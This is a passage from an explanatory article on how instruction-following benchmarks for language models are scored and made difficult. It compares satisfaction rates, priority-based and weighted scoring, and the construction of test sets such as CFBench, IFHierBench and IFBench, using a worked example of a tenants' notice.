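| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

CSR narrows the range of possible ISR values considerably when it is very close to 1, but only slightly when it is around 0.8. The range also widens as constraints are added. With ten constraints and *c* = 0.9, the lower limit is 0, and ISR is 0.35 if the constraints are satisfied independently.

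The independence formula tends to give too low a figure when its only input is an average, even if failures within each request are independent. Suppose each request has five constraints, and a model meets all of them in half of the requests and each one with probability 0.8 in the other half. The average is still 0.9, but ISR is the average of 1 and 0.33, which is 0.66 instead of the formula's 0.59. Differences in the number of constraints per request have a similar effect.

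The semantic part of COMPLEXIF fits this pattern. Xu and colleagues found that responses met 90.6% of the checklist items, averaged over 14 models, with an average of 6.8 items per task. That is 0.64 misses per task, so the average ISR must be at least 36%, and the independence formula gives 51%. The models' actual scores ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. Variation between tasks could explain why they exceed 51%, as could failures that cluster in the same responses.

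### Weak models, strong models

Zhang and colleagues write that CSR "favors weaker models", while ISR and PSR bring out the differences between stronger ones. Under the independence formula, for requests with five constraints, raising CSR from 0.50 to 0.60 raises ISR by only five points, from 0.03 to 0.08, while raising CSR from 0.80 to 0.90 raises ISR by 26 points. Fixing one missed constraint rarely makes a weak model's response faultless, because a weak model usually misses several per request, while a strong model often misses just one.

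CFBench's results on its harder half show the same pattern for models from 2024 and early 2025. Among the weakest models, Llama 3 70B led Llama 3 8B by 8.0 points on CSR (64.2% against 56.2%) but by only 5.6 on ISR (17.8% against 12.2%). Among the strongest, DeepSeek-R1 led GPT-4o by 4.0 points on CSR (85.6% against 81.6%) and 8.6 on ISR (52.4% against 43.8%).

But ISR also varies more by chance, so a larger gap is not necessarily a more certain one. With 500 requests of five constraints each, independent failures and a CSR of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.6 points for CSR and 2.2 points for ISR. Near that level, a small difference between two models is 3.3 times as large in ISR as in CSR, but the random error is 3.7 times as large. ISR therefore makes a strong model's lead look bigger without making it easier to tell whether the lead is real. For weak models ISR is clearly worse. At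 a CSR of 0.5, a small difference is about a third as large in ISR as in CSR, while the random error is still about three quarters as large.

### Choosing a measure

ISR suits decisions about responses that nobody will correct, because it measures how often the whole response is right. Examples are notices that the manager's software sends to tenants automatically, and output read by another program that stops at the first wrong field. Vasileva argues that the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for deployment because in practice all constraints must hold at once. That claim is too strong for the notice, which would still be usable at 85 words.

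CSR is more useful when a person edits the result. With five constraints and a CSR of 0.9, the manager will make an average of one correction for every two notices, however the failures are distributed. CSR also helps developers see what to fix, since they can calculate it separately for length, tone or format. An ISR of 0.59 shows that 41% of the responses failed but not which constraints they broke.

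Comparing ISR between benchmarks requires knowing how many constraints each request contains. If constraints are met independently, a model that satisfies each one 90% of the time (a CSR of 0.9) has an ISR of 0.81 on requests with two constraints and 0.35 on requests with ten.

Developers can combine the two measures when they use these verdicts to train a model. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (UTU Team, 2025) gives a response a reward of 2 if it meets every applicable constraint and −2 if it meets none. Otherwise, the reward is the fraction of constraints met. The 92-word notice would receive 0.8, and cutting it to under 80 words would raise the reward to 2. That last correction increases the reward six times as much as going from three constraints to four. A model that still misses several constraints also gets a higher reward for fixing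 one, which it wouldn't if the reward were ISR alone.

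## What changes when the user's priorities are weighted?

The 92-word notice gets the same CSR and ISR scores as one whose only fault is giving Thursday as the day, although the property manager could send the first as it stands but not the second. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two with the priority satisfaction rate (PSR), checking the primary requirements first and then allowing some misses among the secondary ones.

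### Scoring one response

PSR takes three steps:

1. If the response breaks any primary requirement, it scores 0.
2. Otherwise, let *A* be the share of secondary requirements that the response meets, and calculate 0.5 + 0.5*A*.
3. If the result is greater than 0.8, the response passes and scores 1. If not, it scores 0.

A model's PSR is the share of its responses that pass. The notice has two primary requirements (the day and time, and the addressee) and three secondary ones (length, tone and punctuation). The 92-word version meets two of the three secondary requirements, so its result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.833, and it passes.

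| Notice | Primary met | Secondary met | 0.5 + 0.5*A* | CSR | ISR | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 92 words | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.833 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 92 words and an exclamation mark | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday as the day | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | – | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

### What follows from the rule

The formula's score determines only whether a response passes or fails. Solving 0.5 + 0.5*A* > 0.8 gives *A* > 0.6, so a response passes if it meets every primary requirement and more than 60% of the secondary ones.

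A response that meets every constraint has *A* = 1 and passes, so PSR can never be lower than ISR. The gap between them is the share of responses that pass despite missing a secondary constraint. PSR can be higher or lower than CSR. If every notice in a batch had 92 words but met every other constraint, CSR would be 0.8, ISR 0 and PSR 1. In CFBench's results, PSR lies between ISR and CSR for every model, but the formulas don't require it to be below CSR.

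The number of misses allowed depends on how many secondary requirements there are. If a response misses *k* of *s*, then *A* = 1 − *k*/*s*, and it passes only if *k* < 0.4*s*. No misses are allowed with one or two secondary requirements, one is allowed with three to five, and two are allowed with six. Two misses out of five give a score of exactly 0.8, which isn't enough.

The average CFBench request has only 2.40 secondary requirements, so PSR and ISR must produce the same result on many requests. Oddly, adding an easy constraint that the model meets can also turn a fail into a pass. If the manager had never mentioned exclamation marks, the notice would have only two secondary requirements, and the 92-word version would score 0.75 and fail.

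Zhang and colleagues found that the number of primary requirements affects PSR more than the total number of constraints does. They conclude that users mind an unmet constraint more when there are few constraints and less when there are many. But this pattern is not evidence about users, because the scoring rule itself allows more misses as secondary requirements are added.

### How much PSR changes CFBench's results

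CFBench has an easy half and a hard half, each with 500 requests. The hard half consists of requests that several models struggled with. The table shows results for models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Easy ISR | Easy PSR | Hard CSR | Hard ISR | Hard PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.856 | 0.524 | 0.672 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.836 | 0.864 | 0.831 | 0.460 | 0.616 |
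| o1-preview | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.462 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4o | 0.868 | 0.888 | 0.816 | 0.438 | 0.582 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.844 | 0.882 | 0.799 | 0.408 | 0.564 |
| ERNIE 4 Turbo | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.772 | 0.332 | 0.532 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.792 | 0.826 | 0.783 | 0.370 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.422 | 0.498 | 0.642 | 0.178 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.300 | 0.356 | 0.562 | 0.122 | 0.238 |

On the easy half, using PSR instead of ISR hardly changes strong models' scores. GPT-4o fails 66 requests by ISR, and ten of those responses pass by PSR. On the hard half, it fails 281 by ISR, and 72 of those pass by PSR. Hard requests have more constraints, so presumably more of them have at least three secondary requirements, the minimum for PSR to allow a miss. The other 209 responses either broke a primary requirement or missed at least 40% of the secondary ones. The difference would matter a good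 deal to a user, but the published scores don't show how many responses failed for each reason.

DeepSeek-R1 does best by every measure, yet even with the tolerance it fails about a third of the hard requests. (The paper's text still gives 0.582 as the highest PSR on the hard half, which its own table contradicts.)

Some models change rank. On the hard half, o1-preview meets every constraint in 231 responses and DeepSeek-V3 in 230, but DeepSeek-V3 leads by 308 to 296 on PSR. With 500 requests, a score near 0.6 has a margin of error of about 4.3 points either way, so this 2.4-point lead could easily be chance. The change is clearer between GPT-4 Turbo and ERNIE 4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is 19 responses ahead on ISR but seven behind on PSR, because 100 of ERNIE's imperfect responses pass PSR and only 74 of GPT-4 Turbo's do. That difference of 26 is about twice its standard error, which might mean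 that ERNIE's failures are more often ones users can tolerate. But the full table has many pairs of models, and one of them could differ this much by chance.

PSR is more useful than ISR for comparing weak models. On the hard half, Llama 3 70B's lead over Llama 3 8B grows from 5.6 points on ISR to 9.2 on PSR, and the lead is also larger relative to the random error. DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-4o by about nine points on either measure.

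*Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* averages CSR, ISR and PSR into a single CFBench score instead of reporting PSR separately. The 92-word notice averages 0.60 and the Thursday notice 0.27, so priorities still affect the score, but a reader can't tell whether a model improved by meeting more primary or more secondary constraints.

PSR figures for newer models are scarce. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, give CFBench results for two models of 2025:

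| Model | CSR | ISR | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.0% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

The gaps between ISR and PSR, nine and seven points, are close to those of the older models on all of CFBench (8.2 points for GPT-4o, 8.4 for DeepSeek-R1). The scores themselves are harder to compare. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores slightly below the PSR of 74.0% that Zhang and colleagues report for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, but this may reflect different test settings rather than a decline. Neither result shows how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

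### Does PSR match people's judgement?

Zhang and colleagues tested PSR on 100 requests. Three experts rated the responses of one small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa.

| Automatic method | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers the checklist, PSR combines the verdicts | 0.77 |
| Qwen2-72B answers the checklist, PSR combines the verdicts | 0.72 |
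| GPT-4o scores the response directly | 0.60 |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct passes about half of CFBench's requests by PSR. If the experts also passed about half, and their ratings are treated as pass or fail, kappas of 0.77 and 0.60 correspond to roughly 88 and 80 matching verdicts in 100. That improvement is worthwhile, but its size is uncertain because the sample was only 100.

The comparison does not show that the priorities caused the improvement, because PSR differs from direct scoring both in using a checklist and in treating primary and secondary requirements differently. To isolate the effect of the priorities, the team needed to compare PSR with ISR or CSR calculated from the same checklist verdicts, which they did not do. A sample of 100 would also hardly have been enough. Across CFBench, Qwen2-7B-Instruct has an ISR of 0.391 and a PSR of 0.502, so the two measures would disagree on only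 about 11 responses in 100.

There is also no figure for how well the three experts agreed with one another, so it is unclear how close 0.77 is to the best a judge could achieve. A small model makes many gross errors, but more of the verdicts on a strong model's responses depend on a single missed secondary constraint, so PSR may be less reliable there.

### Who sets the priorities, and the threshold?

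CFBench's annotators marked which requirements were primary without input from the people who wrote the original queries. Three annotators reviewed each item and agreed 94% of the time, but that figure covers the instructions, responses and scoring criteria together, so it does not show how often two people would independently give a constraint the same priority.

The choice of primary constraint for the tenants' notice depends on facts that the request leaves out, even though it seems obvious. If the manager plans to print the notice on a card with room for 80 words, the length is primary, but an annotator who sees only the request can't know this. The manager could say so in the request, and a test could include requests in which users state their own priorities.

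The threshold of 0.8 is also open to question. Zhang and colleagues say they based it on several users' average satisfaction with responses, but they don't say how many users they asked or how much those users differed. The threshold matters because *A* can take only a few values. The table shows how many secondary misses PSR would allow at other thresholds.

| Threshold | 1 secondary | 2 secondary | 3 secondary | 4 secondary | 5 secondary | 6 secondary |
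|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.80 (CFBench) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would make the 92-word notice fail, and at 0.90, PSR would equal ISR on every request with five or fewer secondary requirements. The 0.80 figure came from users of Chinese-language chatbots, and there is little reason to expect it to suit, for example, people who order legal summaries. Anyone who uses PSR for another purpose should ask their own users where to set the threshold, or at least report results at two or three thresholds.

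### Weights instead of a veto

Most later methods give each constraint a weight and report the weighted share that the response meets. Breaking a constraint lowers the score in proportion to its weight, whereas under PSR a response fails if it breaks even one primary requirement.

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) proposes a Constraint Score from 0 to 10. A language model splits the request into constraints and sorts them into mandatory (location, time, subject and action, weight 3), important (qualifiers and quantities, weight 2) and optional (everything else, weight 1). If the addressee counts as a subject, the notice's weights are 3 for the day and time, 3 for the addressee, 2 for the length, 2 for the tone and 1 for the ban on exclamation marks, for a total of 11. The 92-word notice scores 9/11 × 10 = 8.2 and the Thursday notice 8/11 × 10 = 7.3.

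The order is right, but the gap is small, and 7.3 falls in the range that Hao and colleagues read as partial satisfaction. A curt notice that has 92 words and an exclamation mark, but gives the right day and block, gets 6/11 × 10 = 5.5, which they would read as a major failure. Yet the curt notice would serve the tenants better than the Thursday one.

Fixing the priority by type can also misrepresent what matters to the user. Exclusions count as optional, so in a request for a dinner recipe without peanuts, the ban on peanuts would get the lowest weight even if a guest is allergic. Hao and colleagues say they set the weights "intuitively", partly to offset how often each group occurs. But mandatory constraints are already the most common, so giving them the largest weight adds to their influence.

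Measured against human scores for 1,000 responses, the Constraint Score had a mean squared error of 0.50, compared with 4.72 when GPT-4o scored the responses directly. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.7 and 2.2 points. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can apply the method, but not that the weights are right, because the human graders had to calculate the same weighted score.

The weights may not matter much for some purposes. In *Judge Like Human Examiners*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split a reference answer into points and label each one critical, moderate or minor, again with weights of 3, 2 and 1. A response earns full, half or no credit for each point. The points are content from the reference answer rather than constraints in a request, but the arithmetic is nearly the same. On three of their ten tasks, they also tried equal and random weights. The table gives the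 rank correlation with a reference ranking of the responses.

| Weights | Financial questions | Meeting summaries | Questions on several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 0.545 | 0.582 | 0.338 |
| Equal | 0.540 | 0.592 | 0.333 |
| Random | 0.526 | 0.546 | 0.328 |

Yu and colleagues report that correlations drop noticeably without the three-level weights. With equal weights, though, two of the three correlations fall by only 0.005 and the third rises by 0.010. Random weights do somewhat worse. The reference rankings came from GPT-4o rather than people, and the team kept only responses that were far apart in the ranking. Weights matter little when one response is plainly better than another, so this test may understate their value when responses are close in quality.

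### Weights from pairwise comparisons

The strongest evidence for weighting comes from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026). In one of its examples, a user asks for the capital of France. With equal weights, a response that names the wrong city beats the correct answer because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

Their method never asks a language model for a number. It asks which of two criteria matters more for this request, and does so for every pair. Because models can favour whichever option comes first, it asks about each pair in both orders and accepts a preference only if the two answers agree. The results go into a square table *M*. Its entry *mᵢⱼ* is a fixed ratio *α* if criterion *i* matters more than *j*, 1/*α* if *j* matters more, and 1 if neither does or the answers conflict. The weights *w* are the solution of

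*M w* = λ *w*, with all weights positive and adding up to 1,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *M*. If the comparisons are fully consistent, *mᵢⱼ* equals *wᵢ*/*wⱼ* for every pair, and λ equals the number of criteria.

For the notice, suppose the model rates the day and the addressee as more important than each of the other three constraints, rates the constraints within each group as equal, and *α* is 2. Each of the two primary constraints then has a weight of 2/7, and each secondary one has a weight of 1/7. The 92-word notice scores 6/7, or 0.86, and the Thursday notice scores 5/7, or 0.71.

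Comparisons can also contradict each other. If the model ranks the day above the length, the length above the tone and the tone above the day, no set of weights can reflect all three answers. With *α* = 2, the three weights come out equal, and λ is 3.5 instead of the 3 that consistent answers would give. The method uses this excess to detect contradictions. When the excess passes a set limit, the model compares every pair again, this time seeing its earlier answers and reasons. The new table replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

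Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of response pairs, with the better response in each pair labeled. The table shows how often the weighted score picked that response. Precise-IF, which tests precise instruction following, is the set most relevant to constraints.

| Test set | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly by a model | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
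| Precise-IF | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench Chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |

Pairwise weights beat equal weights on all six, by 1.3 to 4.2 points, while weights that a model assigned in one go barely helped and sometimes hurt. All methods used the same checklists and verdicts, so the gains come from the weights alone. The team chose *α* and the consistency limit separately for each test set, which may overstate the gains, but accuracy stayed fairly stable for any *α* of 2 or more.

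On Precise-IF, asking a model for weights several times and averaging them achieved most of the gain from pairwise comparison with fewer questions, reaching 75.6%. Pairwise comparison needs 20 questions for five constraints and 90 for ten, and more if the answers are inconsistent, though the same weights can be reused for every response to a request.

The judge model matters more than the weights, because good weights can't make up for wrong verdicts. With equal weights, accuracy on Precise-IF ranged from 64.7% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge to 73.4% with GLM-5.1. Pairwise weights added only 0.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini.

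The weights also helped when Yang and colleagues used the scores as a reward in training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with a win rate of 51.9% on Arena-Hard, a test of general answer quality. Training raised it to 56.2% with equal weights and 59.8% with pairwise weights.

A weighted average can still put the Thursday notice ahead of the curt one. Suppose each primary requirement weighs *α* times as much as a secondary one. The Thursday notice then earns *α* + 3 of 2*α* + 3 possible points and the curt notice earns 2*α*, so the curt notice scores higher only if *α* is greater than 3. With ten secondary requirements, *α* would have to exceed 10. PSR avoids this error by failing the Thursday notice, but it also fails the curt notice, so it can't rank the two. PSR is therefore better suited to deciding whether to accept a response than to choosing between two imperfect ones, for which a weighted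 average works better.

### When every miss is costly

Weighting constraints by priority adds nothing if the user needs every one of them met. Hong and colleagues point out that missing one critical constraint can make a response unusable, and in some work nearly every constraint is critical. Code is the clearest example, because a function can return the right result, follow the naming rules and still write passwords to a log file. *CIFE* (2025), a test of 14 models on coding requests, found that security and privacy requirements were among the hardest to meet. It also found a large gap between lenient and all-or-nothing scores.

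Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, often use strict scoring too. *OctoBench* (2026) tests coding agents, and *ARE-bench* (2026) tests agents on research tasks. Both count a task as a success only if every applicable checklist item passes. They call this measure the instance success rate, which is the same as ISR, and also report CSR to show which requirements fail. In *CCR-Bench* (2026), a task succeeds only if the model carries it out exactly as instructed.

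Strict scoring also needs no priority labels, so nobody has to guess what the user cares about, and nobody can raise a model's score by calling the constraints it breaks secondary. But it counts a notice that runs one word over its limit as a failure, just like one that gives the wrong day.

If annotators mark every constraint as primary, a response passes PSR only when it meets them all, which makes PSR the same as ISR. Choosing ISR therefore treats every constraint as essential, which is plausible for a payment file but not for most of what people ask chatbots to write. A benchmark could let annotators decide for each request whether every constraint is essential. It could also publish the verdict and priority label for each constraint, so that readers who disagree with a label can change it and recalculate the score.

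## What makes a test set easy or hard?

GPT-4o's ISR on CFBench fell from 86.8% on the easy half to 43.8% on the hard half. Both halves used the same judge and scoring rule, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing where the requests came from. Some test builders classify requests as hard when models fail them. Others make requests harder by adding constraints, nesting them or making them depend on each other.

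### Selecting requests that models fail

Zhang and colleagues divided CFBench's 1,000 requests into an easy and a hard half by a vote among experts and ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The hard half contains requests on which several models had low PSR and which the experts thought people would also find difficult. These requests have more types of constraint, averaging 3.58 against 2.83 in the easy half. The hard half also has more format constraints (241 against 170) and more contradictory ones (137 against 90), but almost the same number of rule constraints (81 against 79).

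Selecting requests that a model failed also lowers its score on them partly by chance, even if they are no harder than the rest. Suppose a model answers 1,000 equally difficult requests and meets every constraint in 70% of its responses, with the failures falling at random. A test builder labels the 300 failed requests as the hard set. On the recorded responses, the model scores 0% on that set and 100% on the rest. If it answered all 1,000 again, it would score about 70% on both, and so would any other model of the same ability. In practice, failures come partly from chance and partly from the model's particular weaknesses, so a second attempt would recover only some of the lost score. A model with different weaknesses would score higher on the same set.

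A vote among ten models weakens this effect but doesn't remove it, and some of it seems to remain in CFBench's results. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both voted, score 43.0 and 43.6 points lower in ISR on the hard half than on the easy half. Three models released after the first version of CFBench, which presumably did not vote, have smaller drops: 34.4 points for o1-preview, 35.0 for DeepSeek-R1 and 37.6 for DeepSeek-V3. o1-preview scores 6.2 points below GPT-4o on the easy half but 2.4 points above it on the hard half. The newer models may just be better at difficult requests, especially o1-preview and R1, which reason before they answer. However, DeepSeek-V3 is not a reasoning model, and its drop is also smaller.

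AdvancedIF relies on failure even more directly. He and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had experts write every prompt and checklist by hand. For conversations, the expert first chatted with a model and then gave the final instructions. A prompt stayed in the benchmark only if the model's last response broke at least one of them. The result is 1,645 test items in three groups:

| Group | Items | Average checklist questions | Average turns |
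|---|---|---|---|
| One complex request | 402 | 7.44 | 1.00 |
| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 6.08 | 7.69 |
| Instructions in the system prompt, which the developer writes | 507 | 9.81 | 11.21 |

By construction, the model used for the filter would have scored 0% on the finished set with its original responses. He et al. do not name the model. Other models from the same family probably share some of its weaknesses, so AdvancedIF may understate their ability relative to equally good models from other families.

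A test set built from an older model's failures also becomes less useful over time. Developers fix many of those failures, and scores rise. Newer models may fail on other requests, including ones the filter removed because the older model handled them well. The set is therefore a poor way to detect whether a new model has become worse at something its predecessor did reliably.

### Keeping only what a strong model can do

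Xu and colleagues filter COMPLEXIF in the opposite direction, keeping only tasks that a strong model has solved. For the part of the benchmark that programs check, they have a language model remove the constraints from a request in an older benchmark, leaving only the topic. They then draw one to three constraints from IFBench and spread them over a conversation of four to ten user messages. A strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, writes the assistant's replies, including up to eight versions of the last one. They keep the task if at least one version meets every constraint.

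This guarantees that the task is possible. Constraints drawn at random can clash with each other or with the topic, and an impossible task would count as a failure for every model without measuring anything. (Three tasks lost the guarantee when a later correction to the checking programs rejected their reference responses.)

The guarantee doesn't make a task easy, even for the model that solved it. If a model meets every constraint with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

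1 − (1 − *p*)⁸

A task the model solves one time in ten therefore has a 57% chance of staying in the set, and a task it solves one time in a hundred has an 8% chance.

This helps to explain why all 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested failed the same 421 (36%) of the 1,168 program-checked tasks analysed. Each model had a single attempt, and the 14 did not include GPT-5.4, which had solved most of the tasks during construction. Tasks that no model solves leave room for future models to improve, but they can't distinguish between current ones. Neither can the 46 tasks that all 14 models solved, so the comparison between models depends on the other 701.

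The filter also removes the hardest tasks that are still possible, so a model would do worse on a set with only the impossible tasks removed. It presumably removes tasks with three constraints more often than tasks with one, because three constraints are harder to satisfy in eight attempts. After filtering, about 65% of the tasks had a single constraint. Xu and colleagues reduced this to 46% by allowing at most 50 tasks for each type of constraint and preferring tasks with several constraints, which cut the set from 2,146 tasks to 1,245.

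The choice of filtering model matters too. Almost every model scored higher on the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved than on those that GPT-5.4 solved, by up to 12 points. Opus 4.6 was also the only filter for the 1,471 tasks with mostly semantic constraints, and it wrote their user messages and checklists. It came first on those tasks with an ISR of 76.5%, 3.6 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Filtering may account for part of that lead, because it removed every task that Opus 4.6 failed eight times in a row.

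### Difficulty by number and variety

Test builders can define difficulty in advance, so that it doesn't depend on which models fail. In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) sort constraints into four categories (content, format, language and length) and define four difficulty levels by how many categories a prompt draws on. They start from a real user's question, add one or two constraints from a new category, discard the prompt if the constraints conflict, and repeat until they reach Level IV. People reviewed every prompt, and a program checks every constraint. The test set has 300 prompts per level.

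The table first shows the average share of prompts that 18 models from 2023 to early 2025 answered correctly. It then shows the share for Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on 7,906 other prompts made by the same process.

| Level | Categories | Constraints | 18 models | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1–2 | 80.8% | 64.7% | 94.3% |
| II | 2 | 2–4 | 62.7% | 40.7% | 88.7% |
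| III | 3 | 3–6 | 49.7% | 27.3% | 85.3% |
| IV | 4 | 4–8 | 36.8% | 12.0% | 84.0% |

The levels work as intended for models that have not trained on such prompts, but they mix the number of constraints with their variety. A Level III prompt can have six constraints and a Level IV prompt only four, so comparing levels can't show whether number or variety makes prompts harder.

How a prompt presents its constraints also affects its difficulty. The 18 models averaged 63% on prompts that included three solved examples with the same kinds of constraint, 57% on prompts that listed the constraints point by point, and 52% on prompts that stated them in running text. The tenants' notice would belong to the last group because it states its constraints in ordinary sentences.

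The final column of the table shows that, after training, Llama 3.1 8B did better on Level IV than the average model had done on Level I. Level IV was evidently hard in large part because the models had little training on these kinds of constraint, so a test set's difficulty depends partly on the models' training.

### Difficulty by nesting

*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) makes prompts harder by putting constraints inside other constraints. It has 600 prompts, 150 at each of four depths. At depth 0, every constraint applies to the whole response, as in "write a poem about a curious cat, in lowercase only". At depth 3, a constraint can apply to one item of a list inside a field inside another field.

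One depth-3 prompt asks for a riddle about the word "key" in the form of a JSON object. The object must have a field called "target_audience", which must contain a field called "Sources". That field must be a list of exactly three different items, and item 2 must be in lowercase. The checking program tests the lowercase constraint in four steps:

1. Read the response as a JSON object.
2. Find "target_audience" in it.
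3. Find "Sources" inside "target_audience".
4. Take the second item and check that it has no capital letters.

If the list is "Folk tales", "school books", "Family games", the constraint passes. If the model puts the same list next to "target_audience" instead of inside it, the program stops at step 3, and every constraint on the list fails. A program that checked the whole response for capitals would reject the correct answer because of the capital letters in "Sources" and "Folk tales".

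The example also shows that assembling prompts automatically can produce requests few people would want, such as a list of sources inside the target audience of a riddle.

GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models Mao and Chen tested, with an ISR of 53.7%. The table includes three of the seven.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 53.7% |
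| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 33.2% |

Mao and Chen attribute the fall in scores to nesting, but deeper prompts also have more constraints. Their overall CSR pools all constraints, so comparing it with the CSR at each depth shows how the constraints are distributed. Depth 3 must have about six times as many as depth 0. If failures were independent, the extra constraints alone would lower GPT-5.5's score from 86.7% to roughly 42% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 78.7% to roughly 23%, close to their actual scores at depth 3. The same calculation predicts about 67% for GPT-5.5 at depth 1, well above the 49.3% it achieved. The first level of nesting therefore seems to lower scores by itself, but for the two strongest models the number of constraints probably explains most of the loss at depth 3.

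IFHierBench's overall score also depends on how many prompts of each depth it includes. Before building it, Mao and Chen examined 1,232 prompt templates from applications on GitHub. A third of the templates nested one format inside another, and only 25 had three or more levels of nesting. In IFHierBench, three quarters of the prompts are nested and a quarter reach depth 3. Reweighting GPT-5.5's results to match the templates' mix of depths would raise its average from 53.7% to about 73%. Including so many deep prompts is sensible for studying nesting, but it makes the overall score a poor guide to how often a typical application would fail.

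### Difficulty by dependence

The constraints in MulDimIF are largely independent, so a model can fix one without touching the others. In ComplexConstraints, a benchmark from 2026, meeting one constraint often makes another harder to meet. Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training and test data, had professionals write the benchmark's 75 prompts based on their own work. A judge model answers 1,559 checklist questions, almost 21 per prompt.

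In one prompt, the model must plan the furniture for an office for a team of six and present the plan as a draft email to the boss with prices and totals. The budget is £3,000, with a limit of £500 per person for everyone except the boss. Desk plants don't count towards the personal limits, standing desks have priority, and one employee has a medical need. A more expensive chair for one person can break the personal limit or the overall budget, or leave too little money for a standing desk.

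Other constraints are implicit. If a restaurant owner asks for a staff schedule and mentions that some employees have religious dietary restrictions, the model is expected to infer that those employees shouldn't prepare pork. Such constraints make the test more realistic, but the checklist then depends on what its writer considers obvious.

Surge AI reports that the top models score under 40%. This score evidently counts only responses that meet every checklist item, because a small model, Qwen3-4B, met 57.9% of the items on similar prompts. With 21 items per prompt, a model that had an independent 96% chance of meeting each one would meet all of them in about 42% of its responses. A score just under 40% may therefore mean that a model misses only about one item per response on average.

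Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the benchmark, since a hard test of professional work gives customers a reason to buy data like its own. It trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 companion examples and reports that the share of checklist items met rose to 73.4%. The model's ISR on AdvancedIF, whose prompts Surge AI also supplied, rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. More convincingly, its score on MultiChallenge, a conversation benchmark by other researchers, rose from 41.1% to 51.2%, so the model had not just learned one company's style.

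### How familiar constraints inflate scores

Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFBench to be hard mainly by making it unfamiliar to models. They asked users of language models which constraints they had tried, wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, and kept the 58 that a program could easily check. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. They attached the constraints to 300 real user prompts that had never been public, and people checked that each constraint suited its prompt.

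The IFBench paper shows how training on particular constraints can raise a score. Its experiments trained a small model on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones, none of them in IFBench. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, so some of what it learned was general. But including more of IFEval's types in the training raised the IFEval score and made little difference on IFBench. The range of numbers in a constraint also mattered. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the 1-to-20 range.

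The same training lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5% to 21.3%. Training for this kind of test can therefore raise a model's instruction-following score while making it a worse assistant.

Ye and colleagues' results also suggest that little of such a gain may carry over to other test sets. Training on MulDimIF prompts raised Qwen3 14B, without reasoning, from 60.0% to 86.4% on MulDimIF but only from 86.1% to 87.1% on IFEval. Llama 3.1 8B, which started lower, gained 51.9 points on MulDimIF and 8.3 on IFEval. The MulDimIF scores alone would greatly overstate the general improvement in both models.

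IFBench's constraints are no longer unfamiliar either. The constraint types and checking programs have been public since July 2025, so developers can train models on them or on close variants. Keeping the prompts secret until release doesn't prevent this, because developers can train on the same constraints with other prompts.

### Scores in 2026

IFEval can no longer separate leading models. Xu and colleagues describe these models' scores as near perfect, and on its 541 prompts, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Newer test sets differ widely in how much room they leave for improvement.

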